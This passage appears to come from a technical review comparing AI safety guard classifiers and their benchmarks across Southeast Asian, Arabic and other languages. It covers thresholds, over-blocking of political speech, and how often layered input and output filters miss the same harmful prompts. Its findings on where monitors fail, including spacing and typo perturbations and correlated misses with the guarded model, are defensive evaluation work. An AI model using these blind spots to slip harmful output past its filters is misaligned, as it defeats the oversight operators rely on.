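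In 2026, the French AI company Mistral released Shieldstral, a smaller guard of this kind. It has 3 billion parameters and takes a yes-or-no question instead of a longer policy, as the AI news site The Decoder reported in *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models*. It calculates its score from the probabilities of "yes" and "no", much as ShieldGemma does.

A Thai operator could ask Shieldstral two questions about each text: "Does this text insult a member of the royal family?" and "Does this text criticise the royal family?" A company concerned only with the law could block text that scores high on the first question and ignore the second score. A school could send text that scores high only on the second question to a teacher. If the law changed, the company or the school could rewrite its questions the same day.

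This works only if the guard can distinguish between similar rules. Mistral trained Shieldstral to do so by including in each example a similar but wrong category that the model had to reject. On a test of rules that differed from those in its training data, Shieldstral had an F1 of 91.3 and gpt-oss-safeguard had 94.1. But 10 of the 12 broad classes in the test had rough counterparts in the training data, according to The Decoder, and a rule based on a Burmese taboo may have none.

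A written rule also can't supply all the knowledge a guard needs to apply it. Tasawong and colleagues instructed three general models to consider the country's cultural norms when judging the prompts about things not to do. AUPRC on prompts in Southeast Asian languages rose by 7.3 points for AI Singapore's SEA-LION v4 but fell by 2.7 for Llama 3.3 70B and 1.5 for GPT-4o. The instruction was general, and a policy that spelled out each norm might have worked better for Llama and GPT-4o.

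On Chu and colleagues' Taiwanese prompts, gpt-oss-safeguard wrongly flagged 7.0% of safe text, more than any other guard they tested. They had given it Llama Guard's policy so that it would apply the same rules as their own guard. The result is therefore a reason for caution about using an imported policy with an adaptable guard, but it doesn't show how the model would have done with rules written for Taiwan.

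### When the policy is in another language

An operator might write the policy in the national language, which its laws and staff use, but this may change the guard's verdicts. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) describes how Mozilla.ai developed policies from a test of chatbots' answers to refugees and asylum seekers. The test had 120 pairs of scenarios across English, Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Sorani Kurdish, and native speakers scored the answers on six rights-based criteria. The team turned recurring failures, such as unsafe referrals and stereotyped assumptions, into written policies in English and Farsi.

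Guards that could read only the text often gave different scores when the same policy was in English and in Farsi. Pakzad doesn't say how large the differences were, and they may not be the same for Korean or Thai. An operator can check for them by running a few hundred labelled local messages through the guard twice, once with each version of the policy. Repeating both runs with the messages translated would show whether the language of the policy or of the message matters more.

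Some of the policies also required facts missing from the text, such as whether an aid organisation exists or whether a law is still in force. The guards often approved answers they could not check. Mozilla.ai therefore built a version that can search the web, and 35 people at a conference compared it with one that can't. The two versions gave the same verdict in 90% of cases. When they differed, the search sometimes confirmed an answer and sometimes exposed a mistake.

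This small demonstration measured agreement, not accuracy, and the results depended heavily on the underlying model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 4.1 tool calls per run, while GPT-5 Nano averaged 0.2, so it hardly used the search. A guard that applies local law would benefit most from search, because a model's knowledge of a statute may be out of date.

### Local rules and political censorship

An operator is subject to the law of its own country, regardless of which categories the guard's developer in California or Hangzhou chose. If Thai law punishes insults to the king, a Thai company has a practical reason to filter them even if its managers think the law is wrong. No list of harm categories is neutral. Meta's includes false information about elections and GovTech's doesn't, and both reflect choices about what matters. Chu and colleagues argue that communities should set safety standards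 that fit their own language and circumstances, instead of accepting limits that come with dominant languages.

The same freedom lets a government or a cautious company use a guard to suppress political speech. The guard blocks a cartoon of a minister just as it blocks a recipe for a bomb, and the user may see the same refusal. A legal duty doesn't answer this objection, because the law itself may restrict dissent. A guard can also go further than the law. It blocks a text before any court has considered it, and if it can't distinguish insult from criticism, it blocks lawful criticism too.

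Categories based on custom are even harder to contest. A user can read a statute and look up how courts have applied it, but "not socially accepted" gives them nothing to cite. Categories based on the majority's customs may also class a minority's ordinary life as offensive. Chu and colleagues note that prompts about same-sex marriage may call for different labels in Singapore and Taiwan. In a country where most people disapprove of same-sex marriage, a filter based on custom could block information that gay users need.

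LionGuard 2, Singapore's guard, has no political category, but its labelling instructions could still lead it to over-block political speech. They class mockery of an institution as an insult and make no exception for government bodies, so a joke about a ministry could count as unsafe. When Tan and colleagues matched other benchmarks to their own categories, they put one benchmark's category for controversial topics and politics under socially unacceptable misconduct, and left another's category for promoting political beliefs unmatched. This doesn't show that LionGuard 2 blocks satire or dissent, and Tan and colleagues don't report how often it flags either.

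The objection is therefore weak against Korea's rules on minors and Singapore's list of protected traits, but much stronger against categories for political speech and against catch-all categories, which can grow without anyone rewriting them. The most direct evidence of political over-blocking is still only those 18 Taiwanese prompts, which a rival's annotators had labelled safe.

Chu and colleagues' labelling rule is a partial solution. They marked a prompt as unsafe only if it posed a clear risk, and left controversial prompts to the chatbot. The chatbot can give a neutral answer with several points of view, while a filter can only pass or block the prompt. This works only if the chatbot handles such prompts well. An operator whose adapted model has lost some of its safety training may be tempted to have the filter block all political topics instead.

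### What outsiders would need to see

Full labelling instructions are much more useful than category names alone. There is a gap, for example, between the name and the definition of Qwen3Guard's political category. Outsiders can criticise how GovTech treats sexual orientation or mockery of institutions only because GovTech published its instructions. A developer could also state whether each category comes from a law, a custom or its own policy, and cite the relevant section of any law.

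Published examples would show which prompts the developer counts as harmful. The Qwen team's political test contains 550 safe prompts and 862 harmful ones. If the team published them with their labels, outsiders could check whether the harmful ones are really falsehoods and measure how often any guard flags the safe ones. A Thai developer could likewise publish labeled examples of lawful criticism and unlawful insult, after a lawyer had reviewed the labels.

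Anyone can also test an open-weight guard with matched pairs, such as the same joke about the head of the government and the leader of the opposition, or the same criticism of a domestic and a foreign ruler. If the guard consistently flags one version more often, it is protecting particular people or institutions, not just applying a general rule against insults or falsehoods. A guard that follows a law protecting only the monarch would also show such a gap, so testers need the developer's stated legal basis to interpret the result.

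These tests don't show how an operator has configured the guard. To show that, the operator would have to disclose which categories it has switched on, its thresholds, any policy it has written, and how many messages it blocks in each category. Publishing exact thresholds might help people evade the filter, but publishing monthly totals by category would not. With those totals, journalists could see a sharp rise in blocked political messages before an election and ask for a sample of the messages.

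## Tests written by native speakers

To find out what a guard catches, researchers need labelled text like what local people write. GovTech built such a test, RabakBench, for Singapore, and a team including AI Singapore built SEA-SafeguardBench for seven Southeast Asian countries. Both teams also used language models or machine translation, so some parts of the tests are closer to what local people write than others.

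### How GovTech made RabakBench

*Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) takes its 1,341 Singlish texts from three sources. Some are comments from local forums, and some are comments that the team turned into chatbot requests with templates. The rest are adversarial prompts written in Singlish by a language model. A guard classified these prompts, and a second model looked for mistakes in the guard's verdicts. The team kept prompts that the guard got wrong, including harmless ones that it flagged. A person then discarded any that made no sense or didn't fit local usage.

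The team attacked five guards in this way: the first LionGuard, Llama Guard 3, and the commercial services of OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft. These five are at a disadvantage because the test includes texts chosen because they defeated at least one of them. The team did not attack LionGuard 2, Llama Guard 4 or Qwen3Guard.

Three language models labelled RabakBench's texts by majority vote. Their agreement with human annotators averaged 0.70 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The same three models labelled LionGuard 2's training data, using the same harm taxonomy. If the models make the same mistakes, LionGuard 2 has probably learned them, and RabakBench will score them as correct.

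The Chinese, Malay and Tamil parts are translations from Singlish. For each language, Singapore-based language professionals agreed on translations of 20 texts over three rounds, writing their own where the model translations had lost the slang or the toxicity. GPT-4o mini then translated the whole set, using the most relevant of those 20 as examples, and each translation kept the label of its Singlish original. The topics are therefore local in all four languages, but a Tamil speaker might have expressed them differently.

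Chua and colleagues chose GPT-4o mini because the embeddings of its translations were closest to those of the Singlish originals. They used the same OpenAI embedding model that LionGuard 2 depends on, which may give LionGuard 2 a small advantage on the translated parts. The comparison also suggests that LionGuard 2 is weak in Tamil because it learned mostly from Singlish embeddings, which are very different from the Tamil ones. Even the Tamil translations that the professionals had approved had a similarity of only 31 out of 100 to their originals, compared with 67 for Chinese and 73 for Malay.

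### LionGuard 2 and its rivals in Singapore

The first five rows below are F1 scores from Tan and colleagues, and the next four are from Chua and colleagues. The last row is the score of a guard that flags every text.

| Guard | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 78.4 | 66.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 60.6 | 54.6 | 65.2 | 73.0 |
| Google Model Armor | 62.5 | 68.3 | 74.0 | 73.4 |
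| Azure AI Content Safety | 66.0 | 67.0 | 66.2 | 48.7 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 64.0 | 69.7 | 66.1 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 |
| WildGuard 7B | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 54.8 | 53.1 | 52.8 | 46.8 |
| Flagging every text | 86.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 |

Tan and colleagues' headings for Chinese and Malay contradict each other. Chua and colleagues' scores for Llama Guard show that the two headings are swapped in the main results, so LionGuard 2 scored 87.8 in Chinese and 78.4 in Malay. The SGHateCheck scores come from the same table, so they are probably 97.4 for Malay and 92.1 for Chinese.

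In Tan and colleagues' tests, LionGuard 2 scored far higher than the other classifiers on Singlish, though Llama Guard 4 and Google's service beat it in Tamil. The tests didn't include Qwen3Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard. Against those two, LionGuard 2's lead shrinks to six points on Singlish and about one in Chinese, and Qwen3Guard is ahead by six points in Malay and 17 in Tamil. Averaged over the four languages, LionGuard 2 scores 80.2 and Qwen3Guard 82.3. An agency whose users write mostly in Singlish would still have reason to prefer LionGuard 2.

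These F1 scores need careful interpretation because 76.6% of the texts are unsafe. A guard that flagged everything would have a precision of 76.6% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 86.7. Only LionGuard 2 beats that, and only on Singlish and Chinese. F1 on this test rewards a guard for flagging a lot, so the other guards can score below 86.7 and still be more useful than one that blocks every message. Neither team reports false positive rates on this test, but Chua and colleagues give an example of over-blocking. Singaporeans talk about jumping onto the train track to express frustration, and most guards flag the phrase as self-harm.

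Another experiment may show the same effect. Tan and colleagues added random misspellings, punctuation and changes of case to the Singlish texts. LionGuard 2's F1 fell by 1.5 points and OpenAI's by 12, but the first LionGuard's rose by six. The errors may have made the first LionGuard flag more texts, since they are unlikely to have made it more accurate.

Some of LionGuard 2's rivals also score lower because their harm categories differ from RabakBench's. LionGuard 2 has an F1 of 56.1 on insults. Llama Guard 4 has 3.0 because its closest category is defamation. On conduct that is legal but socially condemned, LionGuard 2 scores 45.9 and Llama Guard 4 scores 4.7. On explicit sexual content, which both guards cover, they score 48.8 and 50.0. Much of Llama Guard 4's deficit on Singlish may therefore come from which harms Meta chose to cover. An agency that wants to block insults should still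 count the ones Llama Guard 4 fails to flag as misses.

### 391 cases written by hand

The handwritten cases on which LionGuard 2 did so badly in Tamil belong to a test that native speakers of Chinese, Malay and Tamil wrote for Tan and colleagues. The writers aimed for tricky cases, such as harmless requests with alarming words, harmful ones with substituted letters, and role-play. They wrote and labelled the cases before running them, so they could not pick the ones that a particular guard got wrong. These are the percentages that each guard classified correctly:

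| Guard | Chinese | Malay | Tamil | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 40.7 | 70.6 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 81.2 | 70.5 | 66.7 | 72.6 |
| Google Model Armor | 59.8 | 65.7 | 62.0 | 62.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 44.4 | 53.6 | 57.4 | 51.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 53.8 | 39.8 | 36.1 | 43.0 |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 22.2 | 30.7 | 35.2 | 29.4 |
| Flagging every text | 83.8 | 83.7 | 66.7 | 79.0 |

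LionGuard 2 scores highest in Chinese and Malay, but its Tamil result puts it behind Microsoft's Azure service overall. Flagging every case as unsafe beats every guard overall, again because most cases are unsafe. Weighted F1 is a fairer measure because it averages the F1 scores for safe and unsafe cases, weighted by the number of each. Flagging everything would get a weighted F1 of about 76 in Chinese and Malay, while LionGuard 2 gets 85.0 and 81.4, so it can tell safe cases from unsafe ones in those languages.

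Azure's weighted F1 in Tamil, listed as 25.7, must be a misprint. With two-thirds of the cases right and this mix of safe and unsafe cases, the score can't be lower than 53. The test also has only 19 safe cases in Chinese and 27 in Malay, far too few to estimate how often a guard would over-block.

### Seven countries and three kinds of prompt

SEA-SafeguardBench has 21,640 samples, made up of 13,830 prompts and 7,810 responses. It covers English, Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. The Tamil part concerns Singapore. Tasawong and colleagues divided the benchmark into three subsets.

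The general subset tests language without local culture. It has 600 prompt-response pairs from three English safety datasets. Google Translate translated them into each language, and annotators then edited every text to sound natural. They could also make the wording ruder if people would write that way, which should restore some of the harm that machine translation removes.

Native speakers wrote the second subset, called "in-the-wild". They proposed 1,338 topics from their own countries, such as festivals, foods, beliefs and public figures, and wrote safe and harmful prompts on the same topics in English and their own language. Exactly half of the subset's 6,020 prompts are harmful.

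The third subset, "content generation", contains the 3,010 requests about things people should not do in a particular country, each with a response. Each request has an English and a local-language version, so a guard that fails on both probably lacks cultural knowledge or applies a different policy.

These are some of the AUPRC scores. In each cell, the first number is for English and the second is the average for the seven other languages.

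| Guard | General prompts | In-the-wild prompts | Taboo requests | Responses to taboo requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 93.9 / 90.4 | 97.3 / 95.7 | 56.7 / 47.4 | 67.1 / 64.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 92.6 / 84.6 | 94.6 / 84.7 | 46.0 / 32.4 | 60.9 / 53.6 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 86.0 / 83.2 | 97.2 / 95.3 | 52.2 / 55.7 | 56.5 / 54.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1 / 90.6 | 96.3 / 95.3 | 55.0 / 45.9 | 72.6 / 72.9 |
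| LionGuard 2 | 85.6 / 72.7 | 95.8 / 78.5 | 46.7 / 41.9 | 47.8 / 40.3 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 88.0 / 78.3 | 95.3 / 86.4 | 45.5 / 40.3 | Not tested |
| Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) | 80.0 / 74.5 | 88.5 / 83.1 | 37.6 / 30.2 | Not tested |
| Google Model Armor | 79.1 / 72.5 | 86.6 / 75.6 | 40.1 / 33.8 | 69.4 / 59.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B, not trained as a guard | 89.3 / 87.5 | 98.0 / 97.0 | 65.8 / 65.3 | 68.9 / 63.9 |

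The measure may understate how well Google's and Microsoft's services work. They return one of a few severity levels instead of a continuous score, so they can't rank texts within a level.

### What language costs and what culture costs

Across all the systems tested, scores in each subset were 5 to 6 points lower in the Southeast Asian languages than in English. Tamil and Burmese were the hardest. On general prompts in Burmese, OpenAI's service flagged nothing at the usual threshold. It and LionGuard 2 each had an AUPRC of 58.3 on those prompts, and random scoring would get about 58.

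Local subjects alone caused the guards little trouble. Most guards scored above 94 on the in-the-wild prompts in English, because the intent of those prompts is usually clear even to someone who has never heard of the festival or politician they mention. Tasawong and colleagues report that scores on the taboo requests were about 36 points lower than on general prompts, in English as well as in the local languages.

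Part of that drop would occur even if the guards were equally good at both tasks, because 58% of the general prompts are harmful but only 22% of the taboo requests. A guard that scored at random would therefore also lose 36 points. A rough correction is to ask how much of the distance from chance to a perfect score the guards cover:

(AUPRC − chance) / (100 − chance)

| Prompts | Chance | Average AUPRC | Distance covered |
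|---|---|---|---|
| General, English | 58 | 87.9 | 71% |
| General, seven other languages | 58 | 82.5 | 58% |
| Taboo requests, English | 22 | 51.7 | 38% |

By this measure, changing the language lowers the score by 13 points and changing to taboos lowers it by 33. Culture still has the larger effect, though the raw drop overstates the difference. Some of the 33 points may come from the labels. About half of the taboo requests are "sensitive" ones, which the benchmark counts as safe, so a guard that flags them loses points for being stricter than the benchmark.

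The mix of labels matters even more for individual countries. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of only 16.9 on the English requests about Myanmar, and over 40 for every other country. Tasawong and colleagues take this as a sign that the guard knows too little about Burmese culture, but only 8 of the 215 requests about Myanmar are harmful. A guard that caught 80% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 20% of the others would have an F1 of about 23 on the Myanmar requests and about 82 on the general prompts.

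Individual examples are better evidence that cultural knowledge is missing. Llama Guard 3 did not flag a request to explain how to violate Myanmar's traditions of alms-giving, which the annotators considered obviously harmful. It did flag a request they considered fine, for a newsletter saying that people may touch Buddhist monks without asking. Other labels are more debatable. The annotators marked as harmful a request for a blog post saying that criticism of Buddhism is acceptable, which an operator might reasonably want to allow.

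Training a model to be a guard doesn't seem to add this kind of knowledge. Llama Guard 3 did better than Llama 3.1 8B, the model Meta built it from, on general prompts in the local languages (90.4 compared with 83.8), but slightly worse on taboo requests (47.4 compared with 49.9). Gemma 3 27B did better on taboo requests than any guard in the table, though its size makes it more expensive to run. Tasawong and colleagues gave Gemma and the other general models a list of 14 harm categories similar to Llama Guard's, with no category for taboos, so the general models' better results don't come from a more suitable list.

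### Why the two benchmarks disagree

Llama Guard 4 beats Llama Guard 3 on RabakBench but does worse in every column of the SEA-SafeguardBench table. The reversal is very large in Tamil, where Llama Guard 4 is 26 points ahead on RabakBench but has an AUPRC of 76.2 on SEA-SafeguardBench's general prompts, compared with 90.6 for Llama Guard 3.

False alarms could partly explain Llama Guard 4's lead over LionGuard 2 in Tamil on RabakBench. In SEA-SafeguardBench, Llama Guard 4 flagged 45.4% of the safe Tamil prompts but only 9.2% of the safe English ones. Llama Guard 3 flagged 11.2% of the safe Tamil prompts. Three-quarters of the texts in RabakBench are unsafe, so frequent flagging in Tamil would raise F1 considerably. An agency should therefore not choose Llama Guard 4 for Tamil users based on RabakBench alone.

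LionGuard 2 leads on Singlish but is among the weakest guards on SEA-SafeguardBench. An obvious reason is that GovTech did not design it for Thai or Burmese, but language does not explain why it also trails Llama Guard 3 by eight points on general English prompts. Its taxonomy has no category for misinformation, privacy or professional advice, all of which were open to the native speakers who wrote harmful prompts for the in-the-wild subset. Tasawong and colleagues also point out that RabakBench's prompts come from forums and mostly resemble people talking to each other, whereas their own benchmark consists of requests to a chatbot and its answers. LionGuard 2 was trained mainly on forum comments, so it is better prepared to detect insults than elaborate requests that hide their purpose.

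LionGuard 2 also flagged 46.2% of the safe English prompts and 45.0% of the safe Malay ones. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the prompts come from safety datasets in which many harmless items resemble harmful ones. But Llama Guard 3 flagged only about 12% of the same prompts in each language. GovTech removed safe texts from LionGuard 2's training data to improve recall, which may have caused the false alarms. An agency that wants an input filter for a general chatbot should test for false alarms before relying on the guard's Singlish score.

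### Choosing a threshold

Tasawong and colleagues found that the usual threshold of 0.5 often makes a guard look worse than it is. F1 for ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B was highest at a threshold of around 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose. On general prompts in Burmese, ShieldGemma 9B had an AUPRC of 75.4, so it ranked many harmful prompts above safe ones. But its F1 at 0.5 was 32.6, which works out to catching only about a fifth of the harmful prompts.

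The best threshold on a benchmark may not be the best for a live service. More than half of the general prompts are harmful, so extra false alarms lower F1 only slightly. If only one message in a thousand were harmful, a threshold of 0.1 might block many more ordinary users than attackers. An operator would need to choose a threshold for each language using a sample of its own traffic.

For some guards, such as Gemma 3 27B, changing the threshold hardly affected the results. Gemma flagged 44.2% of safe general prompts in English and 70.5% in Burmese. It ranks taboo requests well, but an operator who used its verdicts directly would block many harmless messages.

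Changing the threshold helps little with ambiguous text, because guards tend to score it as clearly safe or clearly harmful. Telling a model to consider a country's norms doesn't reliably help either. On taboo requests in the local languages, it improved only SEA-LION v4's results. On the English versions, the instruction added 3.5 points to SEA-LION's AUPRC and slightly lowered the scores of Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o. On responses, all three models improved by between 0.2 and 3.2 points.

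Tasawong and colleagues attribute SEA-LION's gain to its pre-training on Southeast Asian text. That may be right, but they didn't try the instruction on Gemma 3 27B, the model AI Singapore adapted to make SEA-LION. Without the instruction, the two models score almost the same on taboo requests (65.4 and 64.7 for SEA-LION, 65.8 and 65.3 for Gemma), so the adaptation alone brought no advantage. The researchers also supplied the correct country each time. A live service would have to infer the country, which is hard when a user in Manila writes in English.

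### SEA-Guard's results

Tasawong and colleagues then built SEA-Guard to address these weaknesses. In the SEA-Guard paper, Tasawong and colleagues report the following AUPRC scores on their benchmark's two cultural subsets, again with English first:

| Guard | In-the-wild prompts | Taboo requests | Responses to taboo requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-Guard 12B | 99.5 / 99.0 | 59.7 / 61.7 | 75.4 / 73.2 |
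| SEA-Guard 4B | 99.3 / 98.8 | 58.3 / 61.2 | 73.7 / 69.4 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 98.0 / 96.0 | 58.7 / 59.4 | 62.8 / 58.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 98.7 / 98.0 | 54.2 / 47.6 | 74.4 / 71.1 |

SEA-Guard's main advantage is that it does well on both prompts and responses. ShieldGemma 27B comes within about two points of it on taboo requests but is far behind on responses. Qwen3Guard nearly matches SEA-Guard on responses but is 14 points behind on taboo requests in the local languages. Even the smallest SEA-Guard, with 4 billion parameters, does better on those requests than the much larger ShieldGemma. But Gemma 3 27B, with no guard training, scored higher in the earlier tests, so SEA-Guard hasn't solved the problem of taboos.

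On general prompts, SEA-Guard 12B scored 95.9 in English and 93.6 in the other languages, slightly above Qwen3Guard 8B in both. Qwen3Guard was slightly better on general responses. SEA-Guard was also more robust to extra spaces inserted into harmful text, an attack that works in any script. Its scores tracked human ratings of severity more closely than Qwen3Guard's, Llama Guard's and ShieldGemma's did, although it still had trouble separating sensitive texts from the rest.

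The paper's text and table differ on some of these results. SEA-Guard 12B averages 79.5 for prompts and 75.2 for responses in the text, but 80.0 and 74.3 in the table. On responses, the 4B model is 0.1 points behind Qwen3Guard 8B in the text and 1.2 points behind in the table. These differences don't change which guard comes first.

Differences between the two papers are a bigger concern, because they involve the same benchmark and the same team. The Ministral-based version of PolyGuard scored 87.5 on general English responses in the benchmark paper and 68.8 in the SEA-Guard paper. Neither paper explains the change. Most other guards' scores moved by only a few points, but in several columns that is still more than SEA-Guard's lead over its closest rival.

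Both regional guards came first, at least in their main language or region, on a test from their own developers. Tan and Chua led both LionGuard 2 and RabakBench, and Tasawong led both SEA-Guard and SEA-SafeguardBench. As with the Korean developers' private tests, a shared definition of harm could explain these results. Tasawong and colleagues also report in a footnote that they tried several base models for SEA-Guard and kept those that performed well on the test sets, which probably makes its scores a little too high. Running SEA-Guard on RabakBench would be a fairer check, but the SEA-Guard paper doesn't include one.

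### Arabic and its dialects

A test in a country's official language may miss how its people write. Arabic speakers use Modern Standard Arabic mainly in formal writing and talk to each other in regional varieties. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) presents 8,270 harmful prompts, all checked by people, in Modern Standard Arabic and in the Egyptian, Lebanese, Moroccan, Saudi and Syrian varieties. It sorts the resulting 49,620 prompts into 12 of the MLCommons hazard categories.

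Abdelnasser and colleagues wanted to measure how safely Arabic language models answer, so they used guards as judges of the answers instead of as filters. They compared the verdicts of Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 4, PolyGuard and the Arabic models themselves with human labels, and used the best judge for their main results. They found that a model's safety in Modern Standard Arabic doesn't predict whether it will be more or less safe in a dialect, and that the average can hide a decline in a particular category of harm.

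These results depend on the guard being equally accurate in every variety. If it misses more harmful answers in Moroccan than in Egyptian Arabic, a model that answers in the user's dialect will look safer in Moroccan than it is. Developers could use the same prompts to test an input filter, since each request appears in six forms and any difference in recall must come from the wording. They would also need harmless prompts in each dialect to measure over-blocking.

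## Whether filtering makes up for lost refusals

How much harmful text reaches users depends on the model as well as the guards around it. Suppose a model complies with a share c of harmful prompts, the input filter misses a share m1 of those prompts, and the output filter misses a share m2 of the harmful responses. If the model and the filters make their errors independently, the share of harmful prompts that bring the user a harmful answer is:

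leakage = c × m1 × m2

In this invented example, adaptation raises compliance from 5% to 30%, and each filter misses 25%:

| Model | No filters | Two filters with independent errors | Two filters that miss the same prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 5% | 0.3% | 1.25% |
| After adaptation | 30% | 1.9% | 7.5% |

If the two filters' errors are independent, the adapted model with both filters lets through fewer harmful responses than the original did without filters. It lets through more if both filters miss the same prompts, because the second filter then adds nothing.

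The answer also depends on whether the adapted model is compared with the original model with or without filters. An operator could have put the same filters around the original, and the adapted model would then leak six times as much as the original in either column. Filters can bring harm back down to the level of the unfiltered original, but they don't remove the difference between the two models.

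Real guards often miss more than 25% of unsafe prompts. In the SEALGuard tests, Shan and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 missed about half of the unsafe prompts in Southeast Asian languages. A filter that misses half would cut the 30% to 15%, still three times the original 5%.

### How much two filters overlap

Engineers call the use of several imperfect safeguards together defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains that the chance of total failure becomes tiny when many safeguards must all fail at once, provided that they fail independently. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two safeguards whose errors are correlated:

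P(both miss) = m1 × m2 + ρ × √(m1 × (1 − m1) × m2 × (1 − m2))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two filters' misses, which is 0 if they are independent. In the invented example, if ρ is 0.5, the filters miss together 15.6% of the time and leakage is 4.7%. If ρ is above about 0.56, the adapted model with filters leaks more than the original did without them.

Results from SEA-SafeguardBench allow a rough estimate of ρ for one guard. Tasawong and colleagues had Llama Guard 3 8B judge both the prompt and the response in each pair. When both were harmful, it gave these verdicts:

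| | Response flagged | Response missed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt flagged | 55% | 16% |
| Prompt missed | 4% | 25% |

Llama Guard 3 missed 29% of the prompts and 41% of the responses. If its errors had been independent, it would have missed both in 12% of pairs, but it missed both in 25%, which gives a correlation ρ of about 0.59. As an output filter, it would have caught only about one in seven of the harmful responses whose prompts it had let through. Using it in both positions would cut the misses from 29% to 25% but require a second check on every exchange.

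The same guard checked both prompts and responses, and it had the prompt as input when it checked the response. Two unrelated guards would probably overlap less. Most of the pairs use general prompts translated into Southeast Asian languages, so the estimate is weak evidence about local taboos.

### When the guard and the model share a weakness

The simple formula also assumes that a guard catches the prompts a model answers as often as those the model refuses. Karne (2026) tested this in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, using 647 harmful requests in English, each worded three ways. Karne sampled eight responses to each from Google's Gemma 4 31B and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. Karne set each guard's threshold so that the guard flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real chats.

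In the middle wording, Gemma answered 71 of the requests, or 11%. The last two columns below compare the leakage that the simple formula predicts with the leakage implied by the guard's recall on those 71:

| Guard | Flagged, all requests | Flagged, answered requests | Predicted leakage | Actual leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 77% | 35% | 2.5% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 89% | 69% | 1.2% | 3.4% |
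| WildGuard | 88% | 73% | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 74% | 39% | 2.9% | 6.7% |

Leakage was two to three times what the formula predicts. Many of the requests the guards caught were ones Gemma would have refused anyway. Karne attributes this overlap to Gemma and the guards both responding partly to how a request is worded, even when its purpose stays the same.

Adding another guard helped little. Karne compared all 21 pairs of seven monitors, three of which read the model's internal activations instead of the text. In 15 pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than independent errors would predict. When each pair flagged any request that either monitor flagged, with false alarms held to 1% in total, no pair beat the best single monitor. Retraining worked better, raising Qwen3Guard's recall on answered requests from 24% to 89% after Karne trained it on harmful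 and harmless requests in several wordings.

A language that neither the model nor the guard knows well could have a similar effect. If neither was trained on a slang term, the guard may not flag it and the model may not refuse. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested guards and chat models on prompts about local situations in ten African languages. Nearly half of the guards had an F1 of 53.1% or less at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones. About half of the prompts were unsafe, so these scores are little better than guessing.

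The chat models were also weak in these languages, which sometimes prevented harm. Azime and colleagues found that when models failed to help with an unsafe prompt, the reason was often poor command of the language rather than a refusal. Adapting a model can remove this accidental protection, while an imported guard misses as much as before, so the model complies with more harmful prompts in the languages where the filter is weakest.

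A regional guard should handle the language better, but it may be closely related to the model it protects. SEA-Guard is linked to SEA-LION by more than its training data, because Tasawong and colleagues built the two smaller SEA-Guard models from Qwen-based versions of SEA-LION. Sharing a base model could cause the guard and the chatbot to share more errors, but it could also help, because the guard would handle whatever local language the chatbot does. Running the guard and the chatbot on the same prompts would show which effect is larger.

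The problem won't be equally serious in every language. A joint testing exercise, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), found that safeguards outside English tended to lag only slightly, and that protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. Zhang and colleagues found that some models are actually less safe in English.

### Harmful answers to harmless prompts

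If a harmless question leads to a harmful answer, only the output filter can catch it. Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar (2025), in *FanarGuard*, give a mild example from their work on an Arabic chatbot. A user asks whether it is OK to eat frog meat, and the model calls it a safe delicacy, which conflicts with dietary norms in many Arabic-speaking societies. More seriously, a model asked about a pesticide's toxicity could go on to explain how to make it.

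In SEA-SafeguardBench, Llama Guard 3 misjudged over 99% of the pairs that combine a safe prompt with a harmful response, often labelling both as safe. It got 87% of the pairs right when both parts were safe.

The 99% figure comes from a test in which Tasawong and colleagues counted sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive responses as harmful. Of the 866 pairs they counted as a safe prompt with a harmful response, 830 have a prompt and a response that are both merely sensitive, and only 18 combine a plainly safe prompt with a plainly harmful response. A pair also counts as misjudged if the guard gets just one of the two labels wrong. The result therefore mainly shows that Llama Guard 3 lets through text that might upset people in a particular country. It is too little evidence that the guard would miss nearly every dangerous instruction that follows an innocent question.

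A guard can also fail on these cases because it learned to judge the prompt instead of the response. The company Astroware AI found this problem in its own output guard, which checks a response as the chatbot writes it. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) tested an early version on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, and the guard judged both answers correctly in only 13.9% of pairs. A guard that looked only at the prompt would give both answers the same verdict and never get both right, so this one came close to ignoring the answers.

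The cause was the training data, in which only 2.2% of 144,721 unsafe responses began with any safe text. The guard could therefore learn to classify a response before processing it. Lenin and colleagues then trained it on 106,043 further responses. About half of these were unsafe, and around half of the unsafe ones turned harmful only partway through. Averaging the parameters of the old and new versions raised F1 on six English tests from 72.8 to 83.6 and cut false positives by 38%.

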